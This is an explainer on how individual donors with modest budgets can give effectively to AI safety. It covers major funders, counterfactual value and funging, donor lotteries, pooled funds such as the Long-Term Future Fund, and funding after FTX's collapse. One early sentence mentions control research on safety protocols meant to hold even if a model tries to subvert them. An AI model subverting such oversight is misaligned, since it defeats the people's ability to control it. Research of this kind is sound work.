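# Effective giving for AI safety by individual donors with modest budgets

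## How a small gift to AI safety can make a difference

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and teaching that aims to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Many of its funders care most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Outside AI companies and governments, the field relies on philanthropy, most of it from a few very rich donors. In 2026 the largest funder awarded up to $160 million to a single new research organisation. How much a donor giving $10,000 a year can add depends on what the recipient would do with the extra money and how the large funders respond to the gift.

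Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples of what such money buys. Technical researchers look for ways to keep AI systems under human control. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, designs safety protocols that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them. Think tanks such as RAND study how governments could secure AI chips and the files that make up a trained model. Training programmes bring new people into the field. ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, for example, pairs early-career researchers with mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety. Donors also fund public advocacy by groups such as PauseAI US, which campaign for limits on AI development.

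Donors who rank AI safety first cite the high stakes and the shortage of money. Coefficient Giving notes that leading AI systems already outperform human experts at some virology tasks relevant to making new pathogens, and many experts expect systems smarter than humans within a decade. These donors argue that if such systems have even a modest chance of causing a catastrophe, work that slightly lowers that chance is worth a great deal.

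Other donors prefer causes whose results they can count. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator that concentrates on global health, estimates that its top charities save a life for every $3,500 to $5,500 donated, according to figures updated in 2025. At that rate, $10,000 a year saves about two or three people. GiveWell warns that its estimates are often highly uncertain, but AI safety has no comparable figure, because nobody can observe the catastrophe that a research grant prevented. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the philosopher Peter Singer describes the new fortunes from AI as a rare chance to act on extreme poverty. Even Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, also gives to global health. In July 2026 it announced $1 billion for GiveWell (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*), about as much as it expects to commit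 to AI safety this year.

### The size of the field and its main funders

That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A July 2026 profile in Observer put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of the money Coefficient Giving directed across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

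Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It awarded a $160 million grant to Resolution, an organization led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs.

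The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of grantmakers, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 56% of the 2026 total. The bulletin lists its 2025 giving as $400 million, but Coefficient Giving's own figure is lower and would reduce its share that year to about 70%. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one listed funder gives to another. The bulletin also omits AI companies' spending on their own safety staff and government schemes such as the Alignment Project, which totals £27 million according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Donors can rely on the finding that one organisation supplies more than half of the philanthropic money, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

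Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises major donors, comes next. It directed about $60 million in 2025, and the bulletin projects $350 million for 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million and plans $100 million for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI, gave the field nothing in 2025, but the bulletin estimates it will give $250 million in 2026.

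These fortunes may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies could reduce several funders' wealth at once. Chen, who founded Manifund, a platform for small public grants, gives no figures.

AI safety is still a much smaller cause than climate, but its neglect is now a somewhat weaker reason to give. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving, still under its old name, estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. The same climate figure is only five to eight times the $1.8 billion that the bulletin's rows imply for AI safety in 2026.

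### What one more dollar does

Large grants from other donors do not by themselves make a small gift pointless. The gift's marginal value depends on how much good the next dollar does, which can differ from the average. GiveWell illustrates this with a hypothetical charity that distributes malaria nets. The charity could spend $1 million in the worst-affected areas and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. It could then spend $2 million more in areas with less malaria and save another 250, at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first million has come in pays for nets in the second group of areas, where saving a life costs $8,000.

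The charity in this example can use $3 million in all. An organisation's room for more funding is the amount it could put to good use beyond what it already expects to receive. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) contains a clear example from outside AI safety, an appeal for Balsa Research, a small group Zvi founded that works on American shipping law. Balsa needs $250,000 to carry on much as it is and hire an editor, and $650,000 to grow as fast as it thinks realistic over twelve months. A gift between those figures pays for specific additions, such as an economic analyst at about $150,000. Extra money beyond $650,000 would do little until the following year. These figures are the fundraiser's own, as they nearly always are, but a donor can at least ask what each additional amount would pay for.

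Room for more funding varies widely across the field. A gift of $10,000 is one part in 16,000 of Resolution's grant and is very unlikely to change any decision there. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, so the same gift could cover an entire grant. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 226 grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025 and 234 through Manifund. Dividing each total by the number of grants gives averages of about $1.8 million and $26,000. For many projects, then, $10,000 is a large part of the budget, though these figures don't show that small grants do more good per dollar.

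A donor also has to consider counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a gift and what would have happened without it. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* applies this idea to charities that get 80% or more of their income from one funder. If such a charity had never existed, its funder would probably have supported something else of value, so the charity's counterfactual impact is only the amount by which its work beats that alternative. One organisation supplies over half the money in AI safety, so the same reasoning applies to a good part of the field.

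### When a foundation fills the gap

Suppose a research group needs $500,000 for the coming year, and a foundation has decided to fill whatever gap remains. If a donor gives the group $10,000 and the foundation responds by reducing its grant and spending the difference elsewhere, the gift has caused funging. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) derives the word from "fungibility", the property that makes one dollar as good as another.

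To see what the gift achieves, suppose that a dollar in the foundation's next-best grant does 80% as much good as a dollar in the group's $500,000 plan.

If the foundation cuts its grant by the full $10,000, to $490,000, the group ends the year with the $500,000 it would have had anyway, and the foundation has $10,000 left for its next-best grant. The donor has in effect funded that other grant, and the gift does as much good as $8,000 spent at the group.

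If the foundation cuts its grant by half the gift, it pays the group $495,000 and moves $5,000 to the next-best grant. The group then has $505,000. If the group can use the extra money as well as the rest, the gift is worth $9,000, with $5,000 of that value coming from the group and $4,000 from the next-best grant.

If the foundation does not react at all, the group has $510,000 and the gift is worth the full $10,000, on the same proviso.

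The proviso matters, because the group said it needed $500,000. If it has little room beyond that, and each extra dollar does only half as much good, the order reverses:

| Foundation's cut | Group receives | Freed for next-best grant | Value if the group has room for more | Value if extra money does half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| $5,000 | $505,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 | $6,500 |
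| None | $510,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

In general, if the foundation withdraws a share *f* of the gift, an extra dollar at the group is worth *m*, and a dollar in the next-best grant is worth *b*, then each dollar given is worth (1 − *f*) × *m* + *f* × *b*. The gift therefore has value as long as the money does some good where it ends up. Funging moves some or all of that money from the donor's choice to the foundation's next-best grant. A donor who trusts the foundation loses little, but one who gave because they disagree with its priorities may lose most of what they hoped for.

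The share *f* can also stand for a probability, since donors rarely know what a foundation will do. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) estimates the chance that another large funder would pay for a malaria medicine programme if GiveWell did not: 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It also estimates that the other funder's money would otherwise do about 14% as much good. With *m* at 1, the formula then implies that a dollar keeps about 83% of its value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. A GiveWell employee called the probabilities "necessarily subjective guesses" and said that GiveWell does not treat displaced money as wasted. But 14% is far below the 80% in the invented example, so the quality of the next-best grant deserves as much attention as the odds of displacement.

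The available evidence on that point for AI safety comes from the funder itself. In 2025 Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. On that estimate, a gift to one of these opportunities would keep only a fifth to a half of its value if it displaced Good Ventures' money. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors at the time, and it gave reasons for the multiple but no calculation. Its budget has since roughly tripled, which may have raised or lowered the multiple.

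Coefficient Giving now says staff time is the main limit on its work. When a small donor saves it a dollar, that dollar may therefore stay in Good Ventures' endowment for some years before it is spent. Coefficient Giving also argues that organisations gain more from money today than from money in two years, so a delayed next-best grant should count for less than an immediate one.

A gift can also lead a foundation to give more. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees want only a minority of their income to come from a single source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. In the example, a $10,000 gift that led the foundation to give another $10,000 would bring the group $20,000. But the foundation's share would otherwise have done $8,000 worth of good elsewhere, so the gift is worth $12,000. GiveWell makes the same subtraction when a charity's spending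 prompts a government to spend as well.

### Three routes for an individual donor

The most obvious route is to give directly to an organisation or researcher. The donor then has to judge both the work and how other funders are likely to respond. A gift is less likely to replace money that another funder would have given if the donor looks for good work that the largest funder will not or cannot support.

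A donor can instead delegate the choice of recipients. In a pooled fund, grantmakers decide where to give the combined gifts of many people. In a donor lottery, each entrant has a chance, proportional to their share of the pot, of directing all of it.

The third route is to give to candidates who favour AI regulation or to groups that lobby for it. US law caps what each person may give to a candidate's campaign, so a billionaire cannot make up for a lack of small donors with one large gift. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving for the charitable fund it announced in October 2026.

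## Individual donors, a dominant foundation and ways to pool small gifts, up to 2021

For roughly its first fifteen years, research on the dangers of advanced AI depended mainly on individual donors. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the development of human-level AI. In 2005 the institute turned to the risk that such a system might harm humanity, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field's early funding to a small group of private donors and name the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, could also get academic grants, but those rarely paid for assistants, contractors or recruits without the usual qualifications.

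People with ordinary incomes mattered too. In its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI raised $589,248 of its $750,000 target from 251 donors, an average of about $2,350 each. Further gifts in November and December made up the shortfall. A $10,000 gift was more than 1% of the target. MIRI told its supporters that gifts in December and January would especially affect its hiring plans for the next two years.

Many such donors had already decided how much to give each year. The philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill in Oxford in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income, for the rest of their working lives, to the organisations they think can do the most good with it. The original pledge was about poverty in developing countries, but the society later opened it to any cause. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the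 most good with a given amount of money or time, grew partly out of the society, and 10% became the customary figure in that movement. A member who earns $80,000 gives $8,000 every year, so most advice for these donors took the budget as fixed and dealt with the choice of recipient.

### What Open Philanthropy's arrival changed

Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015. It added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's call for AI safety research proposals (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, nearly as much as the 251 donors had given in total. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. That grant was about fifty times the amount raised by one of MIRI's fundraisers.

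The effect of a small gift now depended on why the foundation had left a funding gap. In their 2016 suggestions for individual donors, Open Philanthropy staff explained that when they found a gap they wanted to fill, they frequently recommended a single grant to fill all of it. The organisations they suggested to the public were exceptions to this practice.

MIRI was an exception because the foundation doubted its work. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's main research agenda had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that it had limited potential. It believed a case could be made for any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 because that best signalled its attitude. It expected to give the same amount the following year, so a $10,000 gift to MIRI in December 2016 was unlikely to displace much of the foundation's money in the short run. Nick Beckstead, a programme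 officer at the foundation, said MIRI lacked the money to hire at least a couple of promising researchers on trial. Daniel Dewey, who recommended MIRI for Open Philanthropy, asked individual donors to judge for themselves whether its research was worth funding.

A year later, MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. That was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend. The increase was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere, so years of small gifts had helped it qualify. Open Philanthropy usually avoided supplying more than 50% of an organisation's income, because it did not want dependence on one funder to make the organisation fragile.

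Open Philanthropy did not automatically match new gifts, however. It would consider giving more only if MIRI could use the money, the extra work seemed valuable enough, and other donors gave enough to keep the foundation's share at or below half. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $7.7 million for MIRI.

Small donors could also help a nonprofit keep its favourable status as a public charity under US tax law. The nonprofit generally has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the general public, government or other public charities, and gifts from one private donor count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. A $10,000 gift to an organisation with an annual budget of $2.5 million therefore counts in full. Open Philanthropy's staff gave this test as one reason they could not fund all of an animal welfare group's growth.

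At FHI, the need for small gifts shrank faster. An Open Philanthropy grant was expected to raise its unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. Dewey had still recommended FHI to individual donors in 2016, even though the foundation was preparing a grant, because he wanted FHI to have several sources of money. Beckstead thought MIRI had the larger funding gap.

### Who pays when both donors would

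When a large donor and a small one both want to support the same charity, each has a reason to let the other pay. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) illustrates this with two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will fill it, she does best by giving to another charity instead, and Bob has the same incentive if he learns that Alice will. Both therefore gain by keeping their plans private and waiting, which may delay the charity's funding.

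GiveWell was writing about global health, where it advised both the general public and Good Ventures. But Holden Karnofsky, who worked on these rules at GiveWell, also led Open Philanthropy as it entered AI safety. Open Philanthropy was likewise reluctant to be anyone's only funder, and this shaped its AI safety grants.

Telling a charity evaluator about a planned gift can reduce the gift's effect, as a case from 2014 shows. A donor told GiveWell privately that they intended to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, and the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell took the planned gift fully into account, it would steer $1 million of other money away and SCI would still end with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept silent and given at the end of the season, SCI would have ended with $7.3 million. GiveWell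 and the donor settled on the midpoint between these two outcomes, $6.8 million. The donor's $1 million thus raised SCI's income by about $500,000, and the rest went in effect to GiveWell's other recommendations. A foundation cannot negotiate such a compromise with thousands of people who each give $2,000.

For those people, GiveWell relied on timing. Good Ventures set and announced its grants before December, when individuals do most of their giving, so that a later gift would add to the charity's total. In GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Karnofsky and his colleagues compared three more general rules for the foundation.

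Under a rule called "funging", Good Ventures would wait for individuals to give and then fill the remaining gap. Every good charity would receive its full budget, at the lowest cost to the foundation. But donors who understood the rule would have no reason to keep giving, and GiveWell did not want to make an offer that appealed only to people who misunderstood it.

Matching reverses the incentive, because a small gift brings in twice as much if Good Ventures adds a dollar for each dollar from the public. But the public then decides how much the foundation spends and where. A popular charity could receive far more than it can use, while a better but lesser-known one receives too little.

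GiveWell chose a third rule, which it called splitting, under which the foundation pays a fixed share of the gap whatever others do. It set the share at 50%, except for the most valuable needs, which Good Ventures would cover in full. Those needs came to $24.9 million in 2015, while half of the wider set of good opportunities came to about $44.4 million. GiveWell recommended the larger sum.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at FHI who also consulted for Open Philanthropy, showed in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) that a fixed share protects the small donor only within a single year. Suppose a charity has a $1 million gap that carries over until someone fills it. The foundation pays half, $500,000, and then an individual gives $10,000. The remaining gap is $490,000 instead of $500,000, so the foundation's half is $5,000 smaller the next year, $2,500 smaller the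 year after, then $1,250, and so on. If nothing else changes, these reductions add up to the whole $10,000. Shulman noted that the effect is small for one-time needs. In this respect, a new project with a deadline was a better target for AI safety donors in those years than the standing deficit of an institute that the foundation funded every year.

The sharpest critic of splitting was Ben Hoffman, who had worked at GiveWell. His *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* presents a simple alternative, in which the foundation fully funds whatever it judges best without guarding against what other donors might do. He saw no sign that small donors were exploiting Good Ventures, and asked why the foundation should be the first to hold back. He thought that even if splitting was right, a fair division by wealth would put the foundation's share above 80%. On the 2015 figures, that would have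 meant about $71 million instead of $44.4 million. In a longer essay, *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 3*, he argued that splitting makes sense only if effective altruists are very bad at cooperating, which nobody had seriously tested.

Hoffman's remedy also has drawbacks. GiveWell projected that individuals would give its top charities tens of millions of dollars that year. If Good Ventures paid for everything, GiveWell would stop recommending those charities to the public and might lose those donations and any growth in them. When two donors share a favourite charity but disagree about the next-best one, the one who fully funds the favourite also frees the other to fund their own second choice.

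An individual can also decide to disregard the foundation. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* records a proposal by Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that people should give to any charity they think is among the best for the community as a whole to fund. This spares donors much guesswork, but it works poorly where they disagree about which charities are among the best, as they did over MIRI. Many people ignore the foundation without having a theory for doing so. In a conversation whose notes Open Philanthropy (2016) published, the economist S. Nageeb Ali pointed to research on the "warm glow", the satisfaction that donors get from contributing personally. Some donors who give partly for that satisfaction will keep giving even when a foundation is willing to pay instead. The incentive problem is therefore smaller than it is for Alice and Bob, but the warm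 glow doesn't make these donors' gifts more useful.

GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the 2015 rule within a year. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) shifted the question from who should give to when. Money the foundation saved would eventually become its "last dollar", and he tried to estimate how much good that dollar would do. He imagined four developments, each with an independent 10% chance, any one of which would let the last dollar do five times as much good as GiveWell's top charities. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The expected value of saving was therefore about 1.7 times that of giving more to those charities immediately, so saving looked better on average. Karnofsky called this guess "very tentative, unstable".

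One of his four possibilities was that work on AI or pandemics might eventually need billions. He wrote that in 2016 he had seen few opportunities to give in AI. A small donor could therefore no longer assume that an open funding gap meant the foundation was short of money or was waiting for others to contribute their share, because the foundation might have considered the gap and chosen to save instead.

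Hoffman knew of several people who had held back from investigating a possible recipient because they feared interfering with Open Philanthropy. If small donors stop looking, the foundation loses the people most likely to notice what it has missed. This loss is hard to measure, and Hoffman's evidence for it comes from a few acquaintances, but much of the later case for small donors depends on their finding things the foundation has not.

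### How a donor lottery works

Deciding where to give takes about as long for $5,000 as for $100,000. Shulman's *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016) starts from this observation. A person with $5,000 who spends a full working week comparing research groups has probably used time worth a good part of the gift.

Suppose twenty people each put $5,000 into a pot of $100,000. The pot sits in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives donors a tax deduction when they put money in and lets someone recommend grants later. Each entrant holds 5% of the numbers in a draw. The organisers announce in advance which public source of random numbers they will use and the minute they will read it. Whoever holds the drawn number decides which charities should receive the $100,000. The other nineteen have made their donation for the year and have no say in where it goes.

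Each of the twenty entrants has a 5% chance of directing $100,000, so the expected sum is $5,000, the same as they put in. But their expected work falls, because only the winner has to research where to give. If choosing well takes 40 hours, each entrant's expected time is 2 hours. If all twenty had researched their gifts properly, they would have spent 800 hours on the same $100,000.

The gain depends on how much the winner's choice improves. If the 40 hours lead to grants that do 20% more good per dollar than a hurried decision, a $5,000 entry is worth as much on average as a $6,000 direct gift. If the winner funds whatever they would have picked anyway, there is no gain of this kind. A larger sum can also help because a charity's staff will answer more questions from someone with $100,000, and that sum can pay a first salary at a new organisation. But a project that needs only $20,000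 gains more from four certain gifts of $5,000 than from a 20% chance of $100,000. Shulman suggested that small donors aim for pots of roughly $50,000 to $500,000.

### The lotteries of 2017 to 2022

Shulman and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano ran the first draw on 15 January 2017, using Christiano's own donor-advised fund. Eighteen people each put in between $100 and $5,050, for a total of $45,650. The draw used random numbers that a US government institute publishes every minute. Before the draw, Christiano published a digital fingerprint of the terms in *Donor lottery details* (2017), so that any later change would show.

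Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had an 11% chance, won the lottery. He first planned to give $21,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism to employ someone for a year. *Donor Lottery Debrief* (Telleen-Lawton, 2020) reports that he eventually gave the association $25,000 in 2017 and Epidemic Forecasting, a project on the spread of Covid-19, $23,500 in 2020. He took more than three years to give the money away, and neither grant was for AI safety research.

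The lottery then moved to the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that supports the movement, as Deere (2017) announced in *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery*. Adam Gleave won it and explained how he had chosen his recipients in *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018). He wrote mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he picked still had substantial funding gaps. Publishing such a report partly answers the complaint that one person's research benefits only one pot.

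Donor lottery pots grew quickly. In January 2019 one entrant won the right to allocate $500,000. Nearly two years after the draw, Rheingans-Yoo (2020) described the first phase of grants from this pot in *2018-19 donor lottery report, pt. 1* and expected three or four phases in all. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (2019) listed pots of $100,000 and $500,000, and the following year's lottery added one of $20,000. According to the entry *Donor lotteries* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, two winners of a January 2022 draw had $2.5 million to allocate.

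These figures overstate how much small donors put in, because a guarantor promised to cover whatever part of a fixed pot the entrants did not. At one stage the guarantor was Shulman, using funds he controlled at the Centre. If the winning number fell in the guarantor's part, no entrant won, as happened with a $100,000 pot in 2018–19. It is also unclear from the winners' reports whether the lottery improved anyone's giving, because nobody can observe what the same people would have funded with only their own stake.

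### Objections to leaving it to a draw

A common worry is that nineteen of every twenty entrants learn nothing. People who research their own gifts become better at it, and some go on to work for a foundation or start a charity. The organisers replied that donors could enter most of their budget and give the rest directly, for practice. Donors who do this keep up the habit but save less time.

Entrants may also distrust whoever wins, but on average they transfer no money to causes they care less about. In the example, an entrant has a 95% chance of losing control of $5,000 and a 5% chance of gaining control of $95,000 that belonged to others, and each amounts to $4,750 on average. In any single year, however, the whole sum may go to causes outside AI safety, as it did in 2017. Donors who want to avoid this can hold a draw among people who share their priorities. The calculation also does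 not hold if another entrant would fund something harmful and would do it more effectively with $100,000 than with $5,000.

The first lottery had no binding contract and relied on its organizers' reputations for honesty. Six of the eighteen entrants worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, according to a comment under Shulman's *Donor lotteries* (2016). Many of them already knew Christiano and one another. A reader without those connections objected that checking everyone's character would take more time than the lottery saved. Having a registered charity run the lottery largely resolved that objection.

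A donor lottery gives the field the same total whoever wins, so donors who care about results should not mind that the outcome depends on chance, though some people simply dislike the idea. If a donor's $5,000 is a tiny part of an organisation's income, losing the draw will not noticeably affect that organisation's budget. But someone who supplies a tenth of a small group's budget should give directly, because the group cannot rely on a draw to pay salaries.

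Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing donor in the movement, doubted the main premise of donor lotteries. While he was giving away large sums from a well-paid job, he had as much reason as a lottery winner to study his options. He spent little time doing so, the time he spent did not change his views, and he thinks he would have given to the same places with far less money. In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, Kaufman (2022) proposed that people who enjoy this research do it anyway and publish what they find. They might influence enough other donors to get the benefit of winning without holding a lottery. Kaufman also thought the case for lotteries had been stronger in 2016, when far fewer people worked full time on where effective altruists' money should go. His experience is only one case, but it bears directly on the 20% improvement in the example, which has not been measured.

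In *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season*, Deere and Vollmer (2020) promoted the lottery they ran, relying on the general claim that more thought tends to produce better decisions. A commenter on the post argued that people should stay out if they already have an unusual idea that nobody else is likely to fund. By entering, they would trade a gift that adds something new for a small chance of making a larger one, and the movement would lose an experiment. This seems right, especially for people who work in AI safety and hear of small projects before any grantmaker does.

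### How a pooled fund decides

A donor who wants expert judgement without entering a lottery can let someone else choose where the money goes. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 suggestions, Beckstead advised donors to give where they were already confident. Failing that, they should give their money to someone who would choose better than they would, and enter a lottery only if they knew of no such person. He offered to choose for donors himself, through a donor-advised fund that he ran with an anonymous private donor.

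The Centre for Effective Altruism opened this arrangement to the public in 2017, when it launched EA Funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the original four, pays for work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead made its decisions alone until late 2018, when a committee of part-time managers replaced him.

The committee works from applications. A researcher might submit a short plan and a budget, asking for six months' living costs to finish a project. One manager takes the lead, questions the applicant, consults people who know the work, and recommends a decision. The other managers add their judgements before the committee decides which grants to make. The charity that houses the fund checks that each grant is lawful and pays it. Afterwards the managers publish a list of grants, often with their reasons, which donors can use to decide whether to give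 again.

The time saved is similar to the lottery's. If managers spend 400 hours allocating $1 million, that is 2 hours for every $5,000, the same as in the twenty-person draw. Unlike a lottery winner, the managers do the work again the next year, so they remember which applicants delivered and can compare a new request with hundreds of old ones. They can also make grants too small for a foundation to process. But the donor chooses only whether to contribute, and has to trust a few people whose judgement is hard to check because AI safety research may take years to show results.

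Donors who chose the early fund as a second opinion on Open Philanthropy got less independence than it seemed to offer. Hoffman observed that EA Funds' advisers were mostly Open Philanthropy staff, and EA Funds later confirmed that it had historically shared staff with the foundation and received support from it. Beckstead also recommended grants at Open Philanthropy in the same areas. But the fund was not redundant, because it let him act on a view his colleagues there had not accepted. He wrote in 2016 that he favoured larger grants to organisations such as MIRI and 80,000 Hours than the foundation's other decision-makers did, and he thought this was largely why those organisations had funding gaps.

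### Larks's yearly reviews

Donors who preferred to choose for themselves had few independent guides. Charities described their own needs, and the fullest outside assessments came from Open Philanthropy's staff, who had ties to charities in the field. Beckstead had worked at FHI and sat on the board of the charity that included 80,000 Hours.

From 2016 to 2021, a donor writing on the EA Forum as Larks filled part of this gap with a long review each December. The stated aim of Larks's *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, which covers research from 2017, is to do for AI safety donors something like what GiveWell does for global health donors. Larks read and commented on what each organisation had produced during the year, then wrote about where he planned to give his own money. That edition has sections on MIRI, FHI, AI Impacts, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Cambridge's Centre for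 the Study of Existential Risk and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It also covers work from outside these groups.

Like a lottery or a fund, the reviews saved donors time because one person did the reading and everyone could use the results. They also left the decision to the reader, who could read the comments on a paper and disagree. For someone with $3,000 to give, spending a few hours on Larks's review was probably the quickest way to learn what the organisations had done.

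Larks's reviews were only partly comparable to GiveWell's work. GiveWell has a paid staff and estimates the cost of saving a life, whereas Larks was one volunteer and had no equivalent estimates. His method suited groups that published many papers better than training programmes, policy advisers who worked in private or laboratories that kept their results confidential, because these gave a reviewer much less to assess. New projects had nothing to review, so a donor who hoped to be the first to fund one still had to rely on personal knowledge or on a fund's managers.

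## Work that the largest funder left to others, 2022 to 2024

In February 2022 the field gained a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million by the end of the year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. The fund said at its launch that most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its leader was Nick Beckstead, who had once run the Long-Term Future Fund alone.

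FTX collapsed that November. The five people who ran the fund, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned in an open letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022). They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. It had made grants worth around $100 million during its nine months, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry. Anyone who had left a job or hired staff because of a promised grant now needed another funder.

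Open Philanthropy, the obvious place to turn, had just paused most new grants for "longtermist" work, meaning work on humanity's long-run prospects, including AI safety. Its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) explains the pause. The foundation kept its existing commitments and still considered urgent requests, especially small ones. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, the pause ended after Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months, estimated what it could afford to spend each year over 20 to 50 years, and set a higher bar for grants.

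Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people whom the Future Fund had left stranded, but did not guarantee them funding. It eventually recommended $753,162 to help individuals among them change careers, and recorded its grants to affected organisations separately. Donors who could give six figures or more could either contribute to Open Philanthropy's own effort, "effectively funging us", or receive applications and choose among them. Someone with $10,000 had neither option, and for most such donors the practical way to support a stranded researcher was through a pooled fund.

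### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

Applications to the largest of those funds had already more than quadrupled. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* by Asya Bergal, its chair, the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, or roughly $35,000 each.

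The Long-Term Future Fund's income did not keep up with demand. By July 2023 it had $992,871 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month, according to its *April 2023 grant recommendations*. It put on hold about 40% of the grants that had passed its bar, starting with the lowest-ranked. One applicant commented under the report that they had applied in April and emailed twice over four months without a reply. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an essay from the same period, lists the fund's high bar among the reasons independent research was hard to finance.

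The bar is a minimum average rating from the managers, who score applications from −5 to +5. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, managers Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh blended real applications into fictional ones to show what each level of funding would buy.

| Period | Score needed | Six-month budget needed at 2023 demand | Example of a grant within that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
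| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | $7.5 million | $85,000 for a computer scientist to change research field after an earlier training grant produced little |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | $5 million | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests |
| From July 2023 | 2.9 | Between $1 million and $5 million | $120,000 for a researcher with a doctorate to develop a new way of studying how models work inside |

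The examples suggest that the money lost at each step would have gone to less proven people. According to the fund, the higher bar of late 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The scores are the grantmakers' own judgements, so they reflect what the grantmakers valued and are weak evidence of what the projects achieved.

In August 2023, Zhang and Parikh appealed to the public for donations in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023; these are their EA Forum usernames). The fund wanted $6.2 million for six months, including $200,000 for running costs. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% to 45% of its money in 2022 through fixed grants, and now offered $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Zhang and Parikh expected about $700,000 from individuals without an appeal, or $2.1 million with the match.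 They needed another $2 million from donors, and the match would cover only about the first half of it.

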